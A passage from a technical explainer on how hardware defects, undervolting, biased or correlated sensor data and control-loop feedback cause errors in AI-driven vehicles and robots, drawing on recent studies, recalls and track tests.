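The detector may now give the pedestrian a score below the threshold and leave her off its list. An empty list is a normal output, so no range check will reject it. The tracker, planner and brake controller all work correctly, and the shuttle continues at 15 m/s.

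### An aircraft without AI

Corrupted data can also move a machine with no AI function. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command. According to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, the aircraft, apparently a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark, descended for several seconds before the autopilot corrected the deviation.

In November, the European Union's aviation safety agency issued an emergency directive (EASA, 2025) that named a malfunction of an elevator aileron computer, part of the flight-control system, as a "possible contributing factor". The directive required airlines to install version L103+ of this computer and prohibited them from installing version L104. A follow-up directive (EASA, 2026) kept the cautious wording and warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural capability. The US regulator,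 the FAA, also ordered replacements in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

The radiation explanation comes from Airbus. Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* quotes the company's statement that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". EASA cites only the computer malfunction as its reason for the directive. EASA also describes the rest of the flight as uneventful, but Runway Girl Network reports that the plane diverted to Tampa and passengers were taken to hospital.

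Engineers know what the variables in conventional flight software mean, so they can check an elevator command against a physical limit or a second computer's result. They can check a neural network's final command in similar ways, but not most of the thousands or millions of values used to produce it.

### What a defective graphics processor gets wrong

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how defects in a graphics processor change its results. They simulated a production-class data-centre chip down to individual logic gates, which took more than three million simulator hours. In each run, they held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 throughout and executed one of 63 small programs, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication. They compared the output with that of a fault-free run.

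About 25,000 runs produced silent data corruption, and about 28,000 hung or triggered an error signal. The silent cases contained some 600 million corrupted values:

| Type of corruption | Share of corrupted values |
|---|---|
| Value replaced by zero | 50.68% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |
| Other wrong value | 48.31% |

Software often checks for infinities and for "not a number", the code for an undefined result. Here this check would have caught only about 1% of the corrupted values. It might have caught a larger share of the faulty runs, since one infinity or "not a number" is enough to flag a run.

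Many of the zeros came from faults in the control logic, which distributes work within the chip. These faults could prevent a calculation from running, so the output memory kept the zeros it started with. A vehicle that reuses its memory might instead keep the result from an earlier image, which would look even more plausible. In the simulation, control faults often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the two processor clusters. Faults in arithmetic units usually damaged fewer values, but these units take up most of the chip's area, so they account for many of the possible faults.

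Fewer than 40% of the "other" wrong values differed from the correct value in only one bit, so single-bit flips made up less than a fifth of all corrupted values. Tung and colleagues contrast this with reports on ordinary processors, where single-bit flips made up 72 to 98%. The flips also hit low fraction bits more often than exponent bits. Wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, probably because the chip processes data in groups.

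This is a problem for many fault-injection tests, in which engineers introduce errors to observe the effect. They commonly flip one randomly chosen bit. For the 34 m distance, 9 of the 32 bits belong to the sign or exponent, so such a test often creates the extreme values that a range check can catch. It creates too few of the moderate errors that pass the check, and it almost never sets half a layer to zero. A network that still works after thousands of single flips may fail because of one defect in the control logic.

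Tung and colleagues suggest choosing the type of corruption, the number of flipped bits and the affected positions according to the frequencies they measured, but these frequencies apply to permanent defects. A particle strike on a memory cell is a different fault, and a single flipped bit can be a reasonable model of it. The simulated chip was also a reduced version of a data-centre processor running small test programs, so a vehicle's computer could produce a different mix of corruptions.

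### Accepting errors to save energy

Some designers would accept occasional errors in return for longer battery life. A chip's power consumption falls roughly with the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.75 V saves about 31%. But the lower voltage also slows the chip's circuits, and a result may not be ready when the next circuit reads it. The highest bits of a sum are most at risk because they wait for carries from the lower ones.

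Earlier experiments injected faults into conventional robots, including drones running ROS. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) injected voltage-related errors into a newer type of system. Its main test case was JARVIS-1, an agent that plays Minecraft. The agent's planner, a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, divides a task such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks. A controller with 61 million parameters then chooses each action.

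Without protection, the planner's success rate collapsed at around two wrong bits in 100 million. The controller's success rate did not drop notably until about one bit in 10,000 was wrong, an error rate 5,000 times as high. Xie and colleagues give two reasons:

- The planner's instructions apply to many steps, so one bad instruction can send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time. The controller chooses again at the next step and can often correct its mistake.
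- Some values inside the planner are much larger than the rest, and a hardware error can distort the normalisation that follows. In one example, an error moved the mean from 5.36 to 9.93. In a comparable example from the controller, the standard deviation changed only from 7.05 to 7.21.

Parts of the planner not directly followed by normalisation tolerated errors better. The controller's tolerance depended on what the agent was doing. Errors mattered little while the agent wandered looking for trees, but they could prevent it from chopping one down, which requires a precise sequence of actions.

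Xie and colleagues propose three protections. The simplest is a circuit that sets any result outside the expected range to zero. A zero usually does less damage than a huge number, though it does not restore the correct value.

The second protection spreads the planner's large values across several positions. For two values, it multiplies them by the matrix

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

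which turns 8 and 0 into 5.66 and 5.66. Engineers can build this multiplication into the weights beforehand and reverse it in later layers, so the planner's error-free output stays the same. With no very large values left, the circuit can also use a narrower range.

The third protection adjusts the controller's voltage during operation. A small additional network predicts how strongly the controller will favour particular actions. The voltage rises when the predicted preference is strong, which suggests a critical step, and falls when many actions seem about equally good.

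At 0.75 V, the unprotected agent almost never succeeded. Setting out-of-range results to zero restored the success rate to 71% of its error-free level on average, and adding the second protection raised this to 97%. The detection circuits increased chip area by 0.08% and power consumption by 0.10%, and the voltage regulators added another 0.13% and 0.14%. By comparison, performing every calculation twice to detect errors at least doubles the computation required.

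With all three protections, the agent could run at voltages that cut computing energy by an average of 40.6% without lowering its success rate. Tests with four other robot models also showed savings. Savings for the whole chip, including memory access, were 29.5% to 37.3%. Xie and colleagues estimate that a robot's battery would last about 15 to 30% longer, but they did not measure this on a physical robot.

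The range check worked well partly because low voltage mainly affects high bits. The permanent defects that Tung and colleagues simulated mostly changed lower bits or produced zeros, and the check would miss many of these errors. Protection against one cause of bit errors may therefore do little against another.

### Are neural networks naturally tolerant?

In JARVIS-1, the controller tolerates hardware errors but the unprotected planner does not, although both are neural networks. Engineers often describe neural networks as inherently tolerant of such errors, but the planner is a counterexample.

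Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the data used by individual instructions on a real graphics processor while it ran six language models from three families. They ran each model 4,000 times, with one to eight faults per run. Abnormal outcomes generally became more frequent as the number of faults increased. Vulnerability also depended on the model's size and architecture and on the difficulty of the task. Some faults crashed the program, which in a vehicle would mean that the next command does not arrive. Tests that only change values within the network can miss these crashes.

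Measured tolerance also depends on what counts as a failure. Chai and colleagues count any change in the generated text as silent data corruption, even if the meaning stays the same. Xie and colleagues measure whether the agent completes its task within 12,000 steps. The agent can try again after swinging at the wrong block, but a vehicle may not get a second chance to brake. Xie and colleagues typically ran 100 or more trials per setting, too few to rule out a rare but dangerous failure.

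The controller's tolerance also depends on its next decision being better than the last. Xie and colleagues injected transient errors, which vary from one calculation to the next. A permanently defective circuit could distort every image in a similar way, in which case choosing again would not help. The claim of natural tolerance is most convincing for small, scattered and short-lived errors in a network that soon revises its decisions, and it does not justify leaving out hardware protection.

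### A chip that is slower than planned

A hardware defect can restrict an AI function without producing wrong values. Tesla installed its HW3 driving computer in about four million cars sold between 2019 and 2024. The computer has low memory bandwidth, which limits how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory. At the company's shareholder meeting in December 2026, chief executive Elon Musk attributed this to a flaw in the chip's network controller, which uses a third party's design.

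WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), drawing on a report by the news site Electrek, puts HW3's effective bandwidth at one eighth of that of its successor, AI4, instead of the planned one third. In 2019, Tesla gave the bandwidth of each HW3 chip as 68 gigabytes per second, while AI4 reaches 224. Electrek used Musk's one-eighth ratio to calculate an effective bandwidth of 28 gigabytes per second for HW3, about 41% of the 2019 figure. The 28 gigabytes per second is therefore an estimate, not a measurement.

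Suppose a driving network has 1 gigabyte of weights and the chip has to read all of them from memory for every image. This takes about 15 ms at 68 gigabytes per second and 36 ms at 28, which is longer than the 33 ms between images from a camera like the shuttle's. A faster arithmetic unit would not help, because reading the weights would take just as long. Developers could use a smaller network, store the weights with fewer bits or process fewer images, but each of these may make driving worse. HW3 cars currently run v14 Lite, a reduced version of Tesla's software, while AI4 cars have v15.

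The bandwidth problem was public before Musk explained its cause. In April 2026, he said that HW3 could not drive without supervision and called memory bandwidth the "chokepoint", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*. Electrek (2026) gave the one-eighth figure at the time. The Chinese news report *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (凤凰网, 2026) states that Tesla had previously blamed HW3's shortcomings on self-driving needing more computing power than expected. In December, Musk said the flaw was "like" a hardware defect, but did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had discovered it.

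If Tesla's developers planned their networks around 68 gigabytes per second, they relied on a guaranteed bandwidth that the chip did not deliver. But the flaw is probably not the only reason HW3 cars cannot drive unsupervised, since cars with AI4 still need a driver's supervision.

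## Wrong and biased data passed between components

A computer that works correctly and on time can still pass on a wrong number, or a correct number that the next component misinterprets. The receiving component often cannot detect the error, because a distance of 34 m looks the same whether it is accurate, 4 m too long or measured from the wrong end of the vehicle.

### From the camera to the brakes

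The shuttle's detector relies on each image being new and on the camera still pointing where it did at calibration. If a knock turns the camera by one degree, a pedestrian 30 m ahead appears half a metre to one side of her true position. That may put her on the pavement instead of in the shuttle's path, although the images are as sharp as before. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) classify camera, lidar and radar faults, and note that each sensor still appears healthy during a calibration fault. They have also published a fault-injection toolkit, which imitates a crashed camera driver by repeating the last good image. If the road was empty in that image, the detector will keep reporting an empty road.

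The tracker assumes that the detector measures distances from a particular reference point. Suppose the camera sits 1.5 m behind the front bumper. If the detector measures from the camera but the tracker assumes the bumper, every obstacle is 1.5 m closer to the bumper than the tracker calculates. Conventional software can contain the same mistake, but a reviewer can look up the reference point in its code. A neural network learns its reference point from the labels on its training images, so retraining it on differently labelled images can move that point without any change to the code.

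The detector also attaches a confidence score to each detection. A tracker that treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of a real person might start from even odds and, after three such detections in a row, calculate odds of 729 to 1 (9 × 9 × 9). This is correct only if the scores are true probabilities and the errors in the three images are independent, and training guarantees neither. Three in ten detections with this score might be false, instead of one in ten. And if the detector mistakes a shadow for a person in the first image, it will probably do so in the next two, so those detections add very little evidence.

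The planner receives a list of positions and treats any space without an entry as free. It may also receive a distance of 34 m with no indication that the true value could be anywhere from 29 to 39 m. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* observes that robots and vehicles rarely pass uncertainty explicitly between perception, planning and control, and therefore often act aggressively when they should slow down or look again.

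Units can be mismatched at the last interface, between the planner and the brake controller. Suppose engineers replace the planner with a learned policy that outputs braking commands on a scale from 0 to 1. In training, 1 stood for 8 m/s², so an output of 0.5 means 4 m/s². If the brake controller's developers took 1 to mean 6 m/s², the shuttle will brake at 3 m/s² and need 37.5 m to stop instead of 28 m. A range check would not catch the error because all of these values are within range.

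### Errors that averaging does not remove

Many components reduce random error in their data by averaging. If single readings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their errors are independent, the average of $n$ readings has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging 25 distance readings with a standard deviation of 0.5 m therefore reduces the random error to 0.1 m.

Bias is an error that leans the same way each time. If every reading is also 0.4 m too long, so is the average. For a bias of $b$, the mean squared error of the average is

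$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

which is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 m² in this example. More readings reduce only the second term. A cruise controller told to stay 10 m behind another vehicle will reach its target when the real gap is 9.6 m, and keep it there.

Averaging can also make an estimate look more accurate than it is. The system calculates a spread of 0.1 m, so a planner that sets its safety margin at three times the spread allows 0.3 m, which is less than the bias.

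Independence is also a strong assumption, because images taken 33 ms apart have nearly the same lighting, background and viewing angle. If the errors of any two readings have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 25 readings has a spread of 0.29 m instead of 0.1 m, and taking more readings will never bring it below 0.27 m. The Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from successive measurements, relies on similar assumptions about noise, which Bulusu says real systems often violate. He adds that a sensor's slow drift may go unnoticed until the controller reaches its limits or starts to oscillate.

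A recall of glucose sensors shows how a one-sided error can cause harm. People with diabetes use these sensors to decide what to eat and how much insulin to take, and some connect them to an insulin delivery device. In November 2025, the manufacturer Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because their readings were lower than the true glucose level. The recall affected about 3 million sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the low readings, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

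Someone who sees a falsely low reading may eat more carbohydrates or skip a dose of insulin, and either will raise glucose that is already higher than the reading shows. Checking the same sensor again does not help if the next reading is also falsely low. An automatic pump that relied on these readings could make a similar mistake, but the FDA describes wrong decisions by people and does not attribute the injuries to pumps or mention a learned function.

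### How training data produce a bias

A learned function can add a bias of its own. Suppose the shuttle's detector judges distance by how tall a person appears in the image. In its training data, 99% of the people are adults 1.7 m tall and 1% are children 1.2 m tall. Training reduces the average error over all examples, and the network can make that error very low by treating everyone as 1.695 m tall, the average height.

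The estimate is then 3 cm too short for adults 10 m away and 4.1 m too long for children at the same distance. The average error over the whole dataset is about 1 cm, so a test that reports the average would show almost no bias. The network could learn to recognise children by their proportions, but with so few examples this would barely improve its average score. Taking more images of the same child does not help, because her height is the same in all of them.

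When a group is under-represented in the training data, the detector can also score its members too low to include them in its output. This error is also biased in one direction, because it makes the road appear emptier than it is.

Collecting more examples of the missing group may not be enough to remove the bias. *WIDER-FAIR (2026)*, which introduces a dataset for testing the fairness of face detection, reports that earlier studies found that people with dark skin were at a disadvantage even when researchers had balanced the training data. These studies tested face detection in images, so they do not measure how often a vehicle would miss a pedestrian.

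Track tests have measured how strongly clothing affects production cars. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. Each car approached an adult dummy crossing the road at night at 40 km/h. All three had emergency braking that used at least one camera, and two also had radar. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination of clothing and lighting. With low beams and the recommended level of crosswalk lighting, the results were:

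| Car | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with reflective strips in any lighting. The strips marked its limbs and joints in a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person and resembles that on road workers' clothing. Across all conditions, the cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs, but the Subaru hit it in only one of its 53.

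Kidd and Spivey could not establish the cause. They suspect that the strips made the dummy look like separate segments rather than a person. They also suggest that the uniform requirements for test dummies, which wear black shirts and blue trousers in the standard IIHS test, may encourage manufacturers to design narrow algorithms. Too few examples of reflective strips in the training data would explain the result, but the study did not examine those data, and reflections might also have disturbed the cameras directly. Each percentage in the table comes from at most six runs, so the small differences mean little, although the consistent zeros for reflective strips are harder to dismiss.

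### When two sensors miss the same object

A second type of sensor is a common protection against such misses, but it was not always enough in the IIHS tests. Two of the three cars had radar and only one car reliably avoided the dummy, so at least one of the two that failed when the dummy wore reflective strips had radar as well as a camera.

How much a second channel helps depends on whether the two miss the same objects. If each misses a share $p$ of objects, and the misses have a correlation of $\rho$, then

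$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p).$$

If each channel misses 1% of objects ($p$ = 1%) and the misses are independent ($\rho$ = 0), 0.01% of objects are missed by both. With a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to about 0.31%, so the second channel reduces misses by a factor of about three instead of a hundred.

There are good physical reasons to expect a low correlation between the errors of different sensors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars (2017)* argued that radar works well in bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras are impaired by bad weather but not misled by those objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidars, but it may cause a camera to miss an object and a lidar to detect one that isn't there.

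Recorded driving data give a less favourable picture. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their counts give these miss rates, with the last column multiplying the two separate rates:

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
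|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The overall correlation between the two detectors' misses is about 0.40. Part of it comes from distance, since a faraway object produces few pixels and few laser returns. But even within 10 m, the detectors jointly missed nearly twice as many objects as they would have if their misses were independent.

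These miss rates do not describe a car in traffic, because the dataset includes distant objects that hardly matter for braking, the detectors did not combine their data, and a poorly placed detection counted as a miss. The second sensor clearly helped, since exactly one detector found 31% of all objects. Among objects the camera detector found, the lidar detector missed traffic cones far more often than trucks. The data support using both sensors, but not multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often both miss an object.

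Using two neural networks with the same sensor helps less. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested pairs of small networks trained to classify handwritten letters or simple photographs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74 when the networks shared training data, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they did not. Changing the network's architecture made almost no difference. When five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. These were toy tasks with high error rates, so the figures may not carry over to a vehicle, but they make it unwise to assume by default that the networks' errors are independent.

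Gottschalk and colleagues also explain why testing cannot easily settle the matter. Suppose a perception system may fail at most once in 100 million cases. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million test cases without a failure. With two independent channels, each may fail once in 10,000 cases, and about 37,000 test cases per channel are enough. But this smaller number is only sufficient if the correlation between the channels is no higher than about 0.0001, and proving that again takes hundreds of millions of cases.

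### A vehicle that disappears and returns

Errors can also be correlated over time. A detector that misses a vehicle in one image may miss it in the next ten. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated how such gaps affect emergency braking and cruise control. The study changed the detector's output directly and left the controllers unchanged.

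The emergency brake was supposed to engage when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. This time is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. With normal perception, there were no collisions in the highway-following scenario. When the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision.

The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment of the danger, even though the vehicle had been there all along. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, which is 9 m of travel at the shuttle's speed of 15 m/s. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 lost her tracking history in a similar way.

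A steady bias was less dramatic but also reduced safety. When perceived distances were 20% too long, braking on the highway began 0.5 seconds late on average, and the time to collision fell below one second in 18.7% of runs. With this bias, a cruise controller set to stay 1.8 seconds behind another vehicle would stay only 1.5 seconds behind.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Ganiuly and colleagues ran each scenario 120 times with normal perception but do not give the number of runs with errors. Their baseline figures are also hard to reconcile. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of the runs, yet the lowest time to collision was 1.6 seconds, well above the 1.2 seconds that should trigger it. The controller may have calculated a shorter time from imperfect perception than the simulator recorded, but they do not explain the discrepancy. The mechanism is still plausible for any controller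 that discards an object as soon as the detector loses it.

### Why faults and attacks look alike

Ganiuly and colleagues chose errors that attacks on lidar can cause, but a dirty sensor window or a loose connector might also make a vehicle disappear from the list of objects for half a second. The controller receives the same list in each case. Hugues and Cancila point out that a faulty sensor and an attacked one behave similarly from the system's perspective.

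Fault detectors often compare a measurement $y_k$ with the value $\hat{y}_k$ that a model predicts, and raise an alarm if the difference is too large:

$$r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k$$

An offset of 0.4 m changes this difference by the same amount whether ageing or an intruder causes it, but an intruder can choose the offset. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems (2025)* notes that attackers design manipulated data to get past fault detectors, and that most research still treats faults and attacks separately.

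Faults and attacks can call for different responses. Switching to an identical spare sensor may be enough after a fault, but an attacker may be able to manipulate the spare as well. Failure rates are also a poor guide to attacks. A sensor that fails at random once in 10,000 hours is unlikely to do so just as a pedestrian steps into the road, whereas an attacker can wait for that moment.

Faults and attacks can also happen at the same time and mask each other. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems (2026)* warns that separate detectors may then misdiagnose the problem or overlook a threat. It proposes a joint method that assumes the detector knows the target the controller is following. For systems such as small solar plants and batteries, *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs (2026)* finds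 that physical measurements alone do not accurately distinguish faults from attacks, and adds evidence from computer logs. Its method is only partly automatic, so it seems better suited to an investigation than to a vehicle that must react within a tenth of a second.

### Calibration, checks and different sensors

Engineers can calibrate confidence scores against the detector's success rate on test data, so that 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 should be real. This makes the scores more useful to the tracker, but the average can hide poor calibration in some conditions. If 95% of these detections come from daytime images and 92% of those are real, the overall figure is still 90% when only 52% of the night-time detections are real. Calibration also can't help with a pedestrian the detector missed, because she has no score.

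Plausibility checks work best when engineers match them to the fault. Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors with each other to find calibration faults, monitoring each sensor's condition to find damage or dirt, and checking timestamps and image sequences to find software faults. They warn that combined faults, such as a slightly misaligned sensor in fog, can resemble normal variation in the scene and escape checks designed for single faults.

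Moving the sensor can also reveal some biases. If the shuttle drives 10 m towards a parked car, the measured distance should shrink by 10 m. A sensor whose distances are 20% too long will show a decrease of 12 m. A sensor that always adds 0.4 m will show the correct 10 m decrease, so the test will miss its error. Finding this offset requires an independent reference, such as a second sensor or an object at a known distance. The FDA similarly advises users of the glucose sensors to check with a blood glucose meter if a reading does not match their symptoms.

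A check against one perception error can make another worse. Ganiuly and colleagues found that false obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames reduced false braking by 63.7%, but this rule also delays braking for a real vehicle that drops out of detection and returns. Slowing down whenever perception became unstable worked better for these missed vehicles. It cut highway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs and increased average travel time by 6.8%.

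Combining different sensors involves a similar trade-off. If the shuttle brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses fewer people but also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces unnecessary braking, but the shuttle then misses everyone whom either sensor misses.

Many newer systems avoid this choice by feeding all sensor data into one network. *MambaFusion (2026)* describes such a detector, whose training included randomly removing sensors. The detector kept 85.2% of its average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, after losing all its cameras, and 67.3% after losing its lidar. A misaligned sensor is harder to notice than one that has stopped working, because it still delivers data, and the network may continue to rely on them.

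Cao and colleagues tried to make this trust easier to inspect. They used their counts to map how reliable each sensor is at different positions around the vehicle, and four existing detectors used the map to weight their camera and lidar data. Average precision rose by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, although the smallest gain was not statistically significant. The map does not include weather or lighting, so a camera would get the same weight on a clear afternoon as at night in the rain.

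## How errors grow as they go round the control loop

An error in perception affects the data the sensors collect next. If the shuttle's software estimates that the vehicle is 10 cm further left in its lane than it really is, the shuttle will steer right, and the camera will take its next image from a different position. Whether the error shrinks or grows depends on how the whole loop responds to it.

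### A simple model

Let $e_k$ be the shuttle's distance in metres from its planned path at step $k$. A basic model of the loop is

$$e_{k+1} = a\,e_k + w.$$

The factor $a$ is the share of the old error that remains after the controller's correction, and $w$ is the new error added at each step. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* names three sources of new error: uncertain position estimates, simplified models of motion, and changes in the surroundings while the machine carries out a plan.

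If the shuttle starts exactly on its path and $w$ is 0.1 m, the error develops like this:

| Steps | $a$ = 0.9 | $a$ = 1 | $a$ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 m | 1.0 m | 1.26 m |
| 20 | 0.88 m | 2.0 m | 3.31 m |
| 50 | 0.99 m | 5.0 m | 20.9 m |

With $a$ = 0.9, the error settles at $w/(1-a)$ = 1.0 m, where the controller removes 0.1 m per step and the disturbance adds the same amount. With $a$ = 1.05, the error keeps growing. After ten steps the two errors differ only by a factor of about two, so a short test might not show whether the shuttle's error will settle or keep growing.

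In a real vehicle, $a$ also changes with the situation. Suppose it is 0.9 within 1.5 m of the path and 1.05 beyond that. The shuttle could drive for months with an error of 1.0 m, until a gust of wind pushes it another 0.6 m off course. The error then grows, even after the gust has passed.

### What makes errors grow

Strong correction and delay can both increase the magnitude of $a$. Suppose that at every step the controller moves the shuttle towards the path by $g$ times its measured distance from it. If the measurement isn't delayed, $a = 1 - g$, so $g$ = 0.1 gives $a$ = 0.9. With $g$ = 2.05, $a$ is −1.05, and the shuttle swings from one side of the path to the other, a little further each time.

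With current measurements, errors die out for any $g$ between 0 and 2. The upper limit falls to 1 if the measurements are one step old and to about 0.62 if they are two steps old. A correction of $g = 0.8$ therefore works with fresh data, but a delay of two steps exceeds the delay margin, here calculated step by step, and makes the shuttle swing ever wider.

A learned function can also raise $a$ if its training images came from vehicles near the centre of the lane, because its estimates may become less accurate as the shuttle moves away from the centre. If this adds 0.15 m of error per step for every metre the shuttle is off its path, $a$ rises from 0.9 to 1.05. A wheel-speed sensor lacks this weakness because it works equally well anywhere in the lane.

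### Policies that imitate a driver

Much of the theory on this problem concerns imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Standard training methods assume that the policy will face the same kinds of situations in use as in the recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this assumption fails because the policy's actions affect its later inputs.

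Suppose a policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert encounters, and each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the expected total cost $J$ over $T$ steps then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

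*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuitive reason why the loss can grow with the square of the task length $T$. The probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the policy never recovers, it incurs a loss on all $T-t+1$ remaining steps. A longer task has more steps where the first mistake can happen, and also more steps of loss afterwards.

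Suppose a learned planner in the shuttle makes ten decisions per second and agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time:

| Drive | Wrong steps if it recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 20 seconds | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 60 seconds | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |

If the planner never recovers, doubling the drive from 10 to 20 seconds nearly quadruples the expected number of wrong steps. The formula gives an upper limit on this number, and many tasks will stay far below it, but Ross and colleagues note that the number grows with the square of $T$ in some problems.

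Both planners in the table have an accuracy of 99.9% because accuracy is averaged over situations the expert encountered. A skilled driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from it. A test on more recordings of the same driver would have the same gap.

### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train a policy on recordings of the expert and let it perform the task. The expert then states which action they would have taken in each situation the policy reached. The developers add these examples to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat the process.

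One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A policy trained only on a human player's laps did not improve with more training laps, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, each round added about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

The guarantee for DAgger is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

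where $O(1)$ stands for an amount that does not grow with $T$. The error $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any available policy could achieve on the situations from all $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Error grows linearly with task length if $u$ stays roughly constant, as it does when the expert can recover within a few steps. The guarantee also requires enough training rounds, a suitable training method and an expert who can label new situations. If the available policies cannot imitate the expert well in those situations, $\varepsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is of little use.

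A wrong action that nobody can undo, such as driving off a bridge, can make $u$ as large as $T$, so error can again grow with the square of $T$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise finds that, in the worst case, asking an expert for more labels is no better than plain imitation. Collecting the data also means letting a flawed policy drive. This is harmless in a racing game, but a shuttle would need a simulator or a very attentive safety driver.

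### Discrete choices and steering angles

Imitation can avoid quadratic growth even without new data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can require no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one. The training method uses the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. The result requires that the range of possible total costs does not grow with the task's length, and that the set of available policies includes one matching the expert and is not too complex.

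A policy trained by imitation can exactly match a discrete choice, such as left or right, but its continuous actions, such as a steering angle, will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, as they do in the simple model when $a$ exceeds 1. This can happen even in a stable physical system, where disturbances would quickly die out without intervention.

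The proof uses two systems that need different corrections but that a policy cannot tell apart using the demonstrations alone. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and this approach eventually outperformed every learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues also identify conditions that avoid exponential growth. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can be enough, because they include the right actions for situations away from the usual path. In the simulation, using a diffusion policy, which generates actions through a random process, also helped, as did carrying out four or eight actions in a row before using new measurements. But eight steps of the shuttle's planner take 0.8 seconds, during which the shuttle travels 12 m, so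 this last method would delay its response to a pedestrian.

### A robot arm with a locked joint

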